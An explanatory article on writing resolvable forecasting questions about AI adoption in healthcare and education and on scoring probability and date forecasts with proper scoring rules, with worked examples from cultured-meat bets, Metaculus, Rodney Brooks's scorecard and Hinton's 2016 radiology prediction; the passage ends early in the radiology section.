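# Specifying and scoring forecasts of when AI will change healthcare and education

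## Turning a vague prediction into a question that can be settled

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare and education are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do in hospitals and schools, how widely doctors and teachers will use them, and what will change as a result. Many are a single sentence, such as "AI will transform healthcare by 2030". Decision analysts, prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and forecasting tournaments instead use resolvable questions, which are questions about the future whose answers informed people will agree on once a stated date has passed. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which facts will settle it, which source those facts will come from, and how they will determine the answer. A forecaster can assign a probability to such a question, and a scoring rule can later compare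 that probability with what happened.

The prediction that AI will transform healthcare by 2030 is too vague to settle. Suppose that in January 2031 two health economists review the same country's healthcare and agree on every figure. AI software writes up 90% of consultations, and waiting times have fallen by 10%. Life expectancy and the cost of care have hardly changed, and hospitals employ more doctors than in 2025. One economist calls this a transformation because almost no doctor works as doctors did in 2025. The other disagrees because patients aren't living longer or paying less. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because they mean different things by "transform", and whoever made the prediction can side with either. Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, because some people take it to mean before the year begins and others before it ends.

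### The clairvoyance test

A quick way to check whether a question is too vague is to imagine asking it to someone who knows the whole future. If that person would have to ask what you meant before answering, the question needs more work. "Will AI transform healthcare by 2030?" fails this test because it doesn't specify the country, the patients, or what would have to be different.

The test comes from decision analysis, a formal approach to important decisions under uncertainty that developed around Stanford University from the 1960s. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed executives and specialists to turn their judgement into probabilities. The version presented at a conference in 1972, which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of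 Decision Analysis* (1984), contains a checklist to go through before an interview. One item is whether a clairvoyant could give the value of the quantity as a single number without asking for clarification. The price of wheat in a given year fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether you meant the buying or the selling price. The closing price of durum wheat at the Chicago Commodity Exchange on 30 June 1975 passes.

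Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor and a founder of decision analysis, later described the clairvoyant as a person who has perfect knowledge of every event and measurable quantity but no judgement. The lack of judgement matters most for predictions about AI. The clairvoyant could report how many schools bought a tutoring program, but not whether schooling has "fundamentally changed", because that requires judgement.

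Spetzler and Staël von Holstein also found that experts' forecasts depend on conditions they never mention, such as no strikes, no price controls or no war, and that experts excuse a wrong forecast by pointing to the condition that wasn't met. A hospital executive making a forecast about AI may likewise assume, without saying so, that insurers will pay for it. A resolvable question doesn't allow that excuse. If insurers refuse to pay and doctors therefore don't use the software, the question resolves No.

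### Six adoption stages

A question that can be settled must refer to a specific event, and a word like "transform" covers many. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, shows the same problem in a narrower question, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the robotaxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and those events come months apart.

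Predictions about AI in a sector are usually about one of six adoption stages. Capability means the system can do the task under test conditions. Authorisation means a body with the power to forbid the system permits it. Payment means an insurer, a government or another regular funder covers its cost. Use is what doctors, teachers, patients or pupils do with it. Benefit is an improvement in health or learning. An effect on the workforce is a change in how many people do the work, what they earn or which tasks they have. The table follows one imaginary product in each sector through these stages, and every question has a deadline of 31 December 2030.

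| Adoption stage | Healthcare: AI that checks skin lesions | Education: an AI maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will a published study find that such a system, working alone, detects melanoma in photographs at least as accurately as the median dermatologist? | Will a published blind comparison find that such a tutor spots errors in pupils' algebra at least as accurately as the median maths teacher? |
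| Authorisation | Will the US Food and Drug Administration authorise such a system to rule out skin cancer with no doctor checking the result? | Will the Texas State Board of Education approve such a tutor as instructional material? |
| Payment | Will Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pay a fixed national rate for the assessment? | Will Texas set aside state money that schools can spend only on AI tutoring? |
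| Use | Will US family doctors use such a system in at least half of consultations about a suspicious lesion, outside trials and pilots, for a full year? | Will at least half of Texas pupils in grades 6 to 8 use such a tutor weekly, outside trials and pilots, for a full school year? |
| Benefit | Will a randomised trial find fewer late-stage melanomas among patients whose doctors use the system? | Will a randomised trial in at least 50 schools find higher state test scores after a year with the tutor? |
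| Effect on the workforce | Will the United States have fewer practising dermatologists than in 2025? | Will Texas public schools employ fewer maths teachers per 1,000 pupils than in 2025? |

The questions in the table are abbreviated, and most still lack a data source. Those in the use row are about routine use, which means use in a stated share of eligible patients or pupils, outside trials and pilots, for a stated period. The stages can happen in a different order from the one in the table. Teachers can use a general chatbot that no board has approved, and a hospital can buy software from its own budget years before an insurer pays for it.

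Engineers have a precedent for such a scale. In a discussion in Tetlock (2015), *Edge Master Class 2015*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that people described the maturity of a technology in very fuzzy terms until NASA introduced its technology readiness levels, which run from laboratory demonstration to use on a mission. Peter Lee added that DARPA, the US defence research agency, used the levels to allocate funding. The levels measure whether a device works and is ready to fly, but most arguments about hospitals and schools concern what happens after that point.

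### The parts of a question

A complete question has seven parts, beginning with the event. Defining the event takes most of the work, and question writers tend to repeat that work each time. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an attempt to share it through a set of open-source definitions with version numbers. A writer can tag a question with a particular release so that later improvements to the wording don't affect old forecasts. One entry counts a job as automatable once a machine can outperform the median employee at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. Every job in a school could meet that standard before any school had automated one, because the machines could still cost far more than a school would pay. The entry defines capability, and a forecaster who read it as a definition of use would make large errors.

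The population is the next element to specify, because it supplies the denominator. If large hospitals buy first, the share of patients served will pass 50% before the share of hospitals does. The threshold is the number that separates Yes from No, together with the period over which it must hold. The deadline needs two dates, one for the event and a later one for the figures to be published. FutureSearch recommends putting the date in the question itself so that it isn't lost when the question is copied into a spreadsheet.

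The remaining parts are a data source, a fallback source and a rule for disputes. The data source should be a named publication, ideally regular figures from a reliable public body. The fallback replaces it if publication stops, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) points out is a greater risk for longer forecasts. In disputes, forecasting platforms mostly either cancel the unclear question, which wastes the effort of everyone who worked on it, or hand it to an arbiter, in which case forecasters may end up predicting the arbiter's decision instead of the event.

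Here is a question for the use stage with all seven parts. Norland and its survey are invented.

> Will general practitioners (GPs) in Norland use AI in at least 50% of consultations for suspected skin cancer during 2030? A consultation is included in the total if the patient is 18 or older and the GP records the national code for suspected skin cancer between 1 January and 31 December 2030. It counts as AI use if software assesses a photograph of the lesion and the GP opens the assessment before deciding whether to refer the patient. Consultations in a research trial or a pilot stay in the total but do not count as AI use. The answer is yes if the first published edition of the National Practice Survey for 2030 gives a share of 50.0% or higher. If no edition appears by 30 September 2031, the health ministry's count from practice software logs will be used instead. If the ministry publishes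 no count by 31 December 2031, the question is void and nobody receives a score. Three people, whom the organiser names in advance and who make no forecasts themselves, settle disputes by majority vote. If the wording is unclear, they decide by the question's purpose, which is to find out whether AI has become an ordinary part of how GPs check skin lesions.

If the government discontinues the survey in 2029, the software logs will settle the question instead. The answer may then be different, because the survey relies on what GPs remember and the logs record what they clicked. The two could easily differ by several percentage points, so a forecaster who expects a share near 50% also has to guess whether the survey will still exist.

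Suppose instead that the largest region began a "pilot" in 2027 and has renewed it every year since, and that the pilot now covers all the region's practices. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether it is still a pilot, so the wording fails. One fix is to count a scheme as a pilot only during its first 24 months, a cutoff that is arbitrary but that everyone can apply.

A software supplier might also switch the feature on for every practice in a single update, only for GPs to ignore it. If the question were about practices that "have" AI, the share would jump to nearly 100% overnight. The Norland wording partly avoids this by requiring the GP to open the assessment, but if the assessment pops up by itself, the logs may record every consultation as use. Requiring GPs to note whether they agreed with the software would solve this problem, but only if somebody collects those notes, so the available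 data limit how good the definition can be.

No question writer will foresee every ambiguity. As an easy check, FutureSearch suggests reading the reasons that forecasters (in its case, AI agents) give for their numbers. If the forecasters argue about what the question means, the criteria are too loose.

### How questions go wrong

A question can specify a date, a price and a place and still be ambiguous. *Cultured Meat Predictions Were Overly Optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of cultured animal product (meat grown from cells, without slaughter) for less than $100. On 19 December 2020, the 1880 club in Singapore sold the first chicken nuggets of about 70% cultured meat, at S$23 (roughly US$17) for two dishes. But 1880 is a private members' club,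 which might not count as a restaurant, and it was unclear whether it sold the nuggets regularly. By October 2021 it had stopped offering them because of production delays. At another point it claimed to have ten takeaway portions a week, on Thursdays, but a volunteer tried twice to order some and failed.

People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a members' club is a restaurant, or whether ten portions on a Thursday count as regular sales. Gil also questions whether the sales had to be continuing at the end of 2021 or could have happened at any time before then. The bettors needed an arbiter, who remained unsure of the decision even after making it. By contrast, a similar question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), drew forecasts from 679 people and resolved Yes on the day of the Singapore sale. Its title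 does not contain the word "regularly", which probably explains much of the difference.

A question can also be clear and still miss what people care about. Gil calls such questions misaligned and gives the example of a contract on the betting site Tradesports about a North Korean missile test. The launch took place, but the contract resolved No because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which treated the specifics as secret. A question can also resolve Yes when the event people care about hasn't happened. The Dictionary comes with a database of 76 questions about AI progress and a list of faults found while writing them. For example, a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab would resolve Yes if the United States took over General Motors in a financial crisis, because General Motors has a self-driving research division.

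Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, put the requirement as a pair of conditional probabilities. Let *E* be the important event and *Y* the event that satisfies the criteria. A good indicator has

P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1.

The missile contract broke the first condition, and the General Motors case would break the second. A question about whether hospitals "have" AI could also break the second, because a software update can produce *Y* in a hospital where no doctor does anything differently.

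Tighter wording does not always cure misalignment, and sometimes allowing a little discretion works better. The database gives a high robustness rating to a question on whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. A reported score on a particular set of problems would settle it. So would a council of experts who were 95% confident that a competent lab could reach that score if it tried, or that a result on some other test was equally impressive. The question then depends on the council's judgment, which Gil accepts where people trust the arbiter and an exact rule looks likely to misfire. Exact rules are more likely to misfire when money is at stake, because people have a reason to meet the letter of the criteria. In a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream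 and offered more if he deleted tweets, and he then deleted many. A software supplier with a stake in the Norland question could similarly game it by making assessments open automatically.

A clear question can still be uninformative if its threshold is too low or too high. We learn little from forecasts on "Will any hospital use AI in 2030?" or "Will every pupil in the country have an AI tutor by 2030?" because the answers are nearly certain. In the database's financial example, global investment in AI research is almost sure to stay below $100 trillion, but thresholds between about $30 billion and $1 trillion would have been worth asking about in 2019. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that for the tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015, the organisers chose questions to which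 a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That range is a sensible default for adoption questions, though it excludes unlikely events that would matter a great deal. If nobody knows which threshold will be informative, a writer can use several, such as 10%, 50% and 90% of consultations.

### Several questions for one claim

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive. A tournament can only handle questions such as whether there will be a clash around contested islands or how high defence spending will be, and policymakers learn rather little from each answer. Tetlock proposes clusters of resolvable questions that each help a little to answer the big one. A cluster for "AI will transform healthcare by 2030" might include the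 healthcare column of the table above and versions of it for other kinds of medical AI.

Each answer should then shift belief in the broad claim by an amount that depends on a likelihood ratio:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | claim true) / P(answer | claim false).

Someone who gives the claim even odds might expect a Yes to the Norland question with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A Yes would then double the odds and raise the claim's probability from 50% to 67%, while a No would multiply the odds by 0.4/0.7 and lower the probability to 36%. Further questions work the same way, but multiplying their ratios is valid only if the answers are independent given whether the claim is true. The answers about payment and use probably aren't, so a Yes to both is weaker evidence than two independent Yeses would be.

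Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the same class, objected that a string of separate Chinese actions might not add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed that they might not, and claimed only that the answers would shift the debate toward one side or the other. The objection is stronger for AI, because the two economists of 2031 mean different things by "transform" and will therefore choose different likelihood ratios. They will still disagree about how much each answer matters, but they can write down their ratios beforehand. Tetlock would have the disputants propose the questions themselves and state how far each answer would change their minds. In his most ambitious version, two rival camps each contribute ten or twenty questions on which they expect an advantage, and a camp wins by doing better than its rival on both sets.

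Forecasters have limited attention, and each question added to a bundle leaves less for the others. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use language models to write and settle questions in bulk, which should make long bundles less work. Automation does not fix the other problem, which is that the more precise a question is, the less of the original claim it captures. A Yes for Norland would establish something about GPs, skin and one country. Ten more questions of that quality would still leave out much of what people meant by "transform".

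A question can keep more of the original claim by leaving the vague word in and letting a panel decide whether it applies. Tetlock credits Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the idea of asking forecasters whether a panel of experts will judge, at a stated date, that Russia has become more aggressive. A clairvoyant could report the panel's verdict, though not aggressiveness itself. Forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion, including any fashionable views its members share.

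### Base rates and reference classes

Once a question is fixed, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. That set is called the reference class. For example, Dullaghan collected public predictions about cultured meat, most of them from companies in the field. By January 2022, the deadlines had passed for 90 predictions that it would be on the market, and ten had come true, a base rate of 11%. Even that figure may overstate the industry's accuracy, because three of the nine successes in the first count were statements that a product was at least some number of years away, which a long delay could only confirm. The collection was also neither systematic nor likely to be representative, and many of the predictions were too vague to settle with confidence.

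The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than the arithmetic does. Tetlock reports that in one year of the IARPA tournament, about 30% of questions resolved in favour of change and the rest in favour of the status quo. A forecaster judging a new claim that a product will reach the market by a given date could start from 30% or from 11%. If the date is more than seven years away, the forecaster could also start from close to zero, because almost nobody in Dullaghan's collection was right at that distance. For medical AI, the possible reference classes include earlier medical software, medical devices in general and new drugs. These have historically differed in translation lag, the time between a named research event and a named event in clinical practice.

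## How forecasts of probabilities and dates are scored

A scorer can turn each probability and its outcome into a number, then compare forecasters' averages over many questions. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 11% base rate for cultured meat predictions, reads about a new product, and gives it a 20% chance of reaching the market on time. That one outcome can't prove the forecast right or wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

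A badly chosen score changes the forecasts people give. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier warned that weather forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than analysing the weather. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because forecasters score best, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

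### The Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast made with complete certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2. Halving them makes them comparable with modern scores.

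To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The score will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the forecaster expects

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecast *p* does not affect *q*(1 − *q*). The other term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. If the score were the unsquared distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 30% and a better score, 0.30, from saying 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this "linear score" as an example of a rule that is appealing but not proper.

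The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast gives Yes a probability of *p*, the score is ln *p* for a Yes and ln(1 − *p*) for a No. It is never positive, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this with respect to *p* is (*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score is highest at *p* = *q*.

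The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 90%. Their log scores are −4.61 and −2.30, and a forecaster who gave it 100% gets minus infinity, which no later score can offset. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) object in *Countdown Regression* that this severity encourages underconfident forecasts. But the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast even when the event happens, which is a drawback for questions about unlikely but important events, such as a national ban on AI in schools.

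Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. They also point out that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so an organiser should choose the rule before seeing any results.

### Scoring a forecast of when

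Many predictions about hospitals and schools concern when something will happen. A forecaster can express this as a curve *F*(*t*), the probability that the event has happened by time *t*. The curve can't fall, and it may level off below 100% because the event may never happen. For example, a forecaster who sees a 30% chance that AI will never be routinely used to check skin lesions should draw a curve that levels off at 70%. Giving only the most likely year would leave out that 30% chance.

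Every point on the curve answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the event will have happened by the end of 2028. We can therefore calculate a Brier score for each deadline and add them up. With a deadline at every instant, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*,

where *H*(*t*) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Lower is better, and if time is in years, so is the score. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is itself proper, so forecasters still have no reason to shade any part of the curve.

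The textbook version of the score adds up the error over all dates and requires a forecast with a finite average date. A curve that levels off at 70% has no finite average, because it leaves a 30% chance that the event never happens. Its error eventually stays at 0.3 if the event happens and at 0.7 if it doesn't, so the total is infinite either way. A forecast that allows for "never" therefore needs a date on which scoring stops.

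Take two forecasters and five yearly deadlines. For the ends of years 1 to 5, A gives probabilities of 10, 30, 55, 75 and 85%, and B gives 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. If the event happens in year 3, the correct answers at the five deadlines are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the summed Brier scores are

A: 0.10² + 0.30² + 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.3875
B: 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.80² + 0.70² + 0.60² = 1.5025.

The log score uses the probability that each forecaster gave to year 3 itself, *F*(3) − *F*(2), which is 25% for A and 10% for B. If the event hasn't happened by the end of year 5, all five correct answers are 0, and the log score uses 1 − *F*(5), which is 15% for A and 60% for B.

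| Outcome | Summed Brier, A | Summed Brier, B | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event in year 3 | 0.3875 | 1.5025 | −1.39 | −2.30 |
| Event in year 5 | 0.9875 | 0.5025 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| No event by the end of year 5 | 1.6875 | 0.3025 | −1.90 | −0.51 |

The two rules give different results if the event happens in year 5. The log score depends only on the probability given to that year, which was 10% for both forecasters, so they tie. B does better on the summed Brier score, because A put 75% on the event happening before year 5 and B put only 30%. Gneiting and Raftery call this property of the summed Brier score sensitivity to distance. It suits adoption forecasts, because a forecast that misses by one year is more useful to a hospital planning for 2030 than one that misses by four.

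One event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Even if A's probabilities were exactly right, the event would have a 25% chance of coming in year 5 or later, which would give B the lower Brier total.

### When the event has not happened yet

A case is censored if the event has not happened when observation ends. If observation ends after year 5, for example, we know only that the waiting time is longer than five years, and the event might come in year 6 or never. As the last row of the table shows, the Brier sum for a censored case stops at the end of observation, and the log score is the logarithm of 1 − *F* at that point. If observation had ended after year 2, the Brier sums would be 0.10 for A and 0.0125 for B, and the log scores would be ln 0.70 = −0.36 for A and ln 0.90 = −0.11 for B.

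The Brier sum has to stop on the same date whether or not the event happened. In predicting when patients would die, Avati and colleagues stopped the sum at the end of observation for patients who were still alive but let it continue for those who had died. They called the resulting score proper, but Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that it isn't in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*.

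Suppose forecaster B thinks there is a 45% chance that the event will have happened by the end of year 6, and the same chance for each year through year 10. If the event happens in year 3 and the sum runs to year 10, those later years add 5 × 0.55² = 1.51 to B's score. If the event hasn't happened by the end of year 5, the sum stops and they add nothing. B could therefore avoid the 1.51, at no risk, by claiming certainty that the event will happen by the end of year 6. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* by cutting off the forecast and the outcome at the same point. The log score doesn't have this problem, as Rindt and colleagues also proved.

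The reason observation ended also matters. When the end date isn't fixed in advance, Jonkers and colleagues have to assume that it carries no extra information about when the event would have happened. That assumption could easily fail for an adoption survey. If a ministry drops its survey because hardly any GPs use the software, treating the question as censored on that date penalizes optimistic forecasts too little. If a maker withdraws a product for good, the event can no longer happen, so the correct answer to a question about that product is 0 at every remaining deadline, and the question shouldn't be treated as censored.

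### Why early results favour optimists

A question that asks whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve Yes on any day before then, but it can usually resolve No only at the deadline. For example, if 100 such questions open in January 2026, each with a true probability of 30%, and 12 of the events happen by the end of 2028, the only resolved questions at that point are 12 Yeses. On those 12, an optimist who said 80% every time has an average Brier score of 0.04, while a forecaster who correctly said 30% has 0.49. At the deadline, with 30 Yeses and 70 Noes, the optimist's average is 0.46 and the other forecaster's is 0.21.

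*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about the dates of AI milestones. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Among questions with distant dates, the ones that resolve soon are bound to be mostly the early ones, so this result doesn't show that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected. The post therefore checked how many of all 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by then. They had given four questions a 25% to 50% chance, and one of those four had resolved, which is roughly what they had predicted.

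The same bias can reveal answers when researchers test AI forecasters on old questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of a set by Tao and colleagues were trivial for the same reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

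For a 2030 deadline, that means waiting until 2031. Forecasters who have given whole curves can be scored sooner. At the end of 2028, a scorer can add up their Brier scores for the deadlines that have passed, on all 100 questions, counting the 88 events that haven't happened as zeros. Until a prediction-market question resolves, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, scores each forecast against the crowd's forecast from the day before. That gives a result straight away, but in the meantime it rewards agreement with the crowd, as does scoring people on how well they predict others' answers.

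### How many questions it takes

Suppose every question in a set has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster says 70% each time and another says 60%. On a Yes, the 70% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). On a No, it is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01,

while the standard deviation of the advantage on a single question is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092, about nine times as large. Averaging over *n* independent questions gives a standard error of 0.092/√*n*. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, we need

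*n* = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340.

The log score needs about 350 questions. Even with that many, the observed gap has only about a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 700 questions. Large errors take far fewer questions to detect, because the required number falls with the square of the error. For someone who forecast 40% every time, about 40 questions would be enough.

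Few collections of AI forecasts are anywhere near that size. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an earlier set of AI questions with 34 resolved, too few to say whether forecasters were biased in any one category. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

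Questions about one sector are also correlated. Twenty questions about AI in US hospitals might all depend on whether Medicare decides to pay, or on what one supplier of record systems includes in its next update. If the score differences on any two of the *n* questions have correlation *r*, the set carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With *r* = 0.3, twenty questions are worth about three. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*, or 3.3. A better use of the effort is to write questions about other countries and other uses of AI that don't depend on the same decision.

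Correlation between questions also creates an incentive to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine somebody in 2023 forecasting US politics for 2025, with the presidential election at 50/50. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every other question as if that candidate had won will do badly half the time, but has a much better chance of topping the ranking than one who answers honestly. In a contest on AI in hospitals, a forecaster could gamble in the same way by answering every question as if Medicare will certainly pay. Under a proper scoring rule, honest answers give the best average score but not necessarily the best chance of coming first, so a contest that rewards only the winner weakens the rule's incentive to answer honestly.

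### Skill against a base rate

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5% of new medical AI products reach routine use within three years, someone who says 5% for every product will average about 0.05 without knowing anything about any of them. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecaster with a reference forecast, usually the historical frequency:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (reference forecast's average score).

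A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the reference has 0. In an example in Brier's paper, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. Saying 20% every time, as a forecaster with only historical records might have done, would have scored 0.44, so the skill was 1 − 0.19/0.44 = 0.57. More recently, Bosse and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on their automatically written questions, 29% of which resolved Yes. Always saying 30%, roughly the historical share of Yeses on Metaculus, would have scored 0.207. The model's skill was therefore about 0.35, which is respectable but less impressive than a comparison with the 0.25 earned by always saying 50% would suggest.

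Both averages have to come from the same questions, because otherwise forecasters could raise their standing by skipping the hard ones. Karger and colleagues therefore make every AI model answer the full set, and they fill in a default forecast wherever one is missing.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. The problem is worst with a single question. Suppose the reference forecast is a base rate of 10% and a forecaster believes the probability is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the reference's Brier score is only 0.01, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. The forecaster would therefore get the best expected skill score by stating about 0.5%. The problem fades as the number of independent questions grows, provided the scorer averages the scores before dividing. With few questions, it is safer to subtract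 the forecaster's score from the reference's. That difference stays proper because the reference's score doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

The reference for a forecast of dates is a curve showing what share of comparable past cases had reached the event after one year, two years and so on. Survival curves for medical devices, which show the share that had not yet reached the event at each age, can provide this reference.

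### Predictions that state no probability

Many public predictions give a date but no probability. The strictest way to score one is to treat it as certain, so that its curve jumps from 0 to 1 on the stated date. The summed Brier score then equals the error in years. Suppose a third forecaster, C, says the event will happen in year 3 and it happens in year 5. C is completely wrong at the ends of years 3 and 4 and scores 2, against 0.99 for A and 0.50 for B. If the event happens in year 3, C scores 0 and beats them both. The log score is no use here, because a single miss gives C a score of minus infinity.

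Few people who say that something "will" happen mean that they are 100% sure. If they are available, it is best to ask them for a number. If not, the scorer can choose a range before the outcome is known, such as 80% to 95%, and report the Brier score for each end. A failed prediction would then score 0.64 at 80% and 0.90 at 95%, and a correct one would score 0.04 and 0.0025. The range is the scorer's guess at what the forecaster meant, so the scores apply only to that reading of the prediction.

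A scorer with a large collection of such predictions can count how many came true without using probabilities, as Dullaghan did for cultured meat. In the resulting base rate, a prediction the speaker was nearly certain of counts the same as one made while thinking aloud.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving and electric cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He gave none of them a probability. "NET 2027" means no earlier than 2027, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

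In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic. His mid-year review in July, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), scored seven more, some of them 18 months early. Six were "no earlier than" (NET) predictions that he counted as right. The seventh, which he conceded was too optimistic, was that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open. None is dated before 2030, and five are "not in my lifetime" (NIML) predictions. Brooks has dropped the long tables and will return to each prediction when its date comes up.

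Some of these results are easy to check. He said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He also did far better than the car and technology executives whose forecasts about self-driving cars he collected in 2017. The dates for 18 of their 20 predictions have passed, and by his count none of those 18 came true.

Other results depend on definitions that Brooks applies himself. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In the January scorecard he grants that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he leaves the prediction open because remote staff sometimes direct the cars and passengers have less choice of where to get in and out than with a human driver. Yet for his prediction that such services would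 not reach 50 big cities before 2028, he decided in July that cars with remote helpers would count. He explains both decisions, and each is defensible. But another scorer who counted Waymo as driverless in both cases would mark the 2032 prediction as already wrong, while the 50-city prediction looks right under either definition.

Other self-graded records have the same weakness. Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct "by my count". That may well be true, but the count would be more credible if someone else had made it using criteria written in advance. Brooks at least leaves the wording of his 2018 predictions unchanged, so that others can regrade them.

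The NET format also makes some predictions easy to get right. A NET prediction is correct if *F* stays near zero until a certain year, whatever happens afterwards, so someone who knew no robotics and expected nothing to change would have got the same six right in July. The six successes are not independent, because most rest on the idea that new technology spreads more slowly than its promoters say. The format can even make a poor forecast count as a success. Brooks now thinks that his dates for people living on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", but because he wrote them as "no earlier than", he expects to check both off as "not wrong".

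## Radiology: the 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thought it "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was "going to do better than radiologists", though "it might be ten years". His prediction is much easier to score than "AI will transform healthcare by 2030" because it has deadlines and a group to compare AI with, but it doesn't specify what AI will do better.

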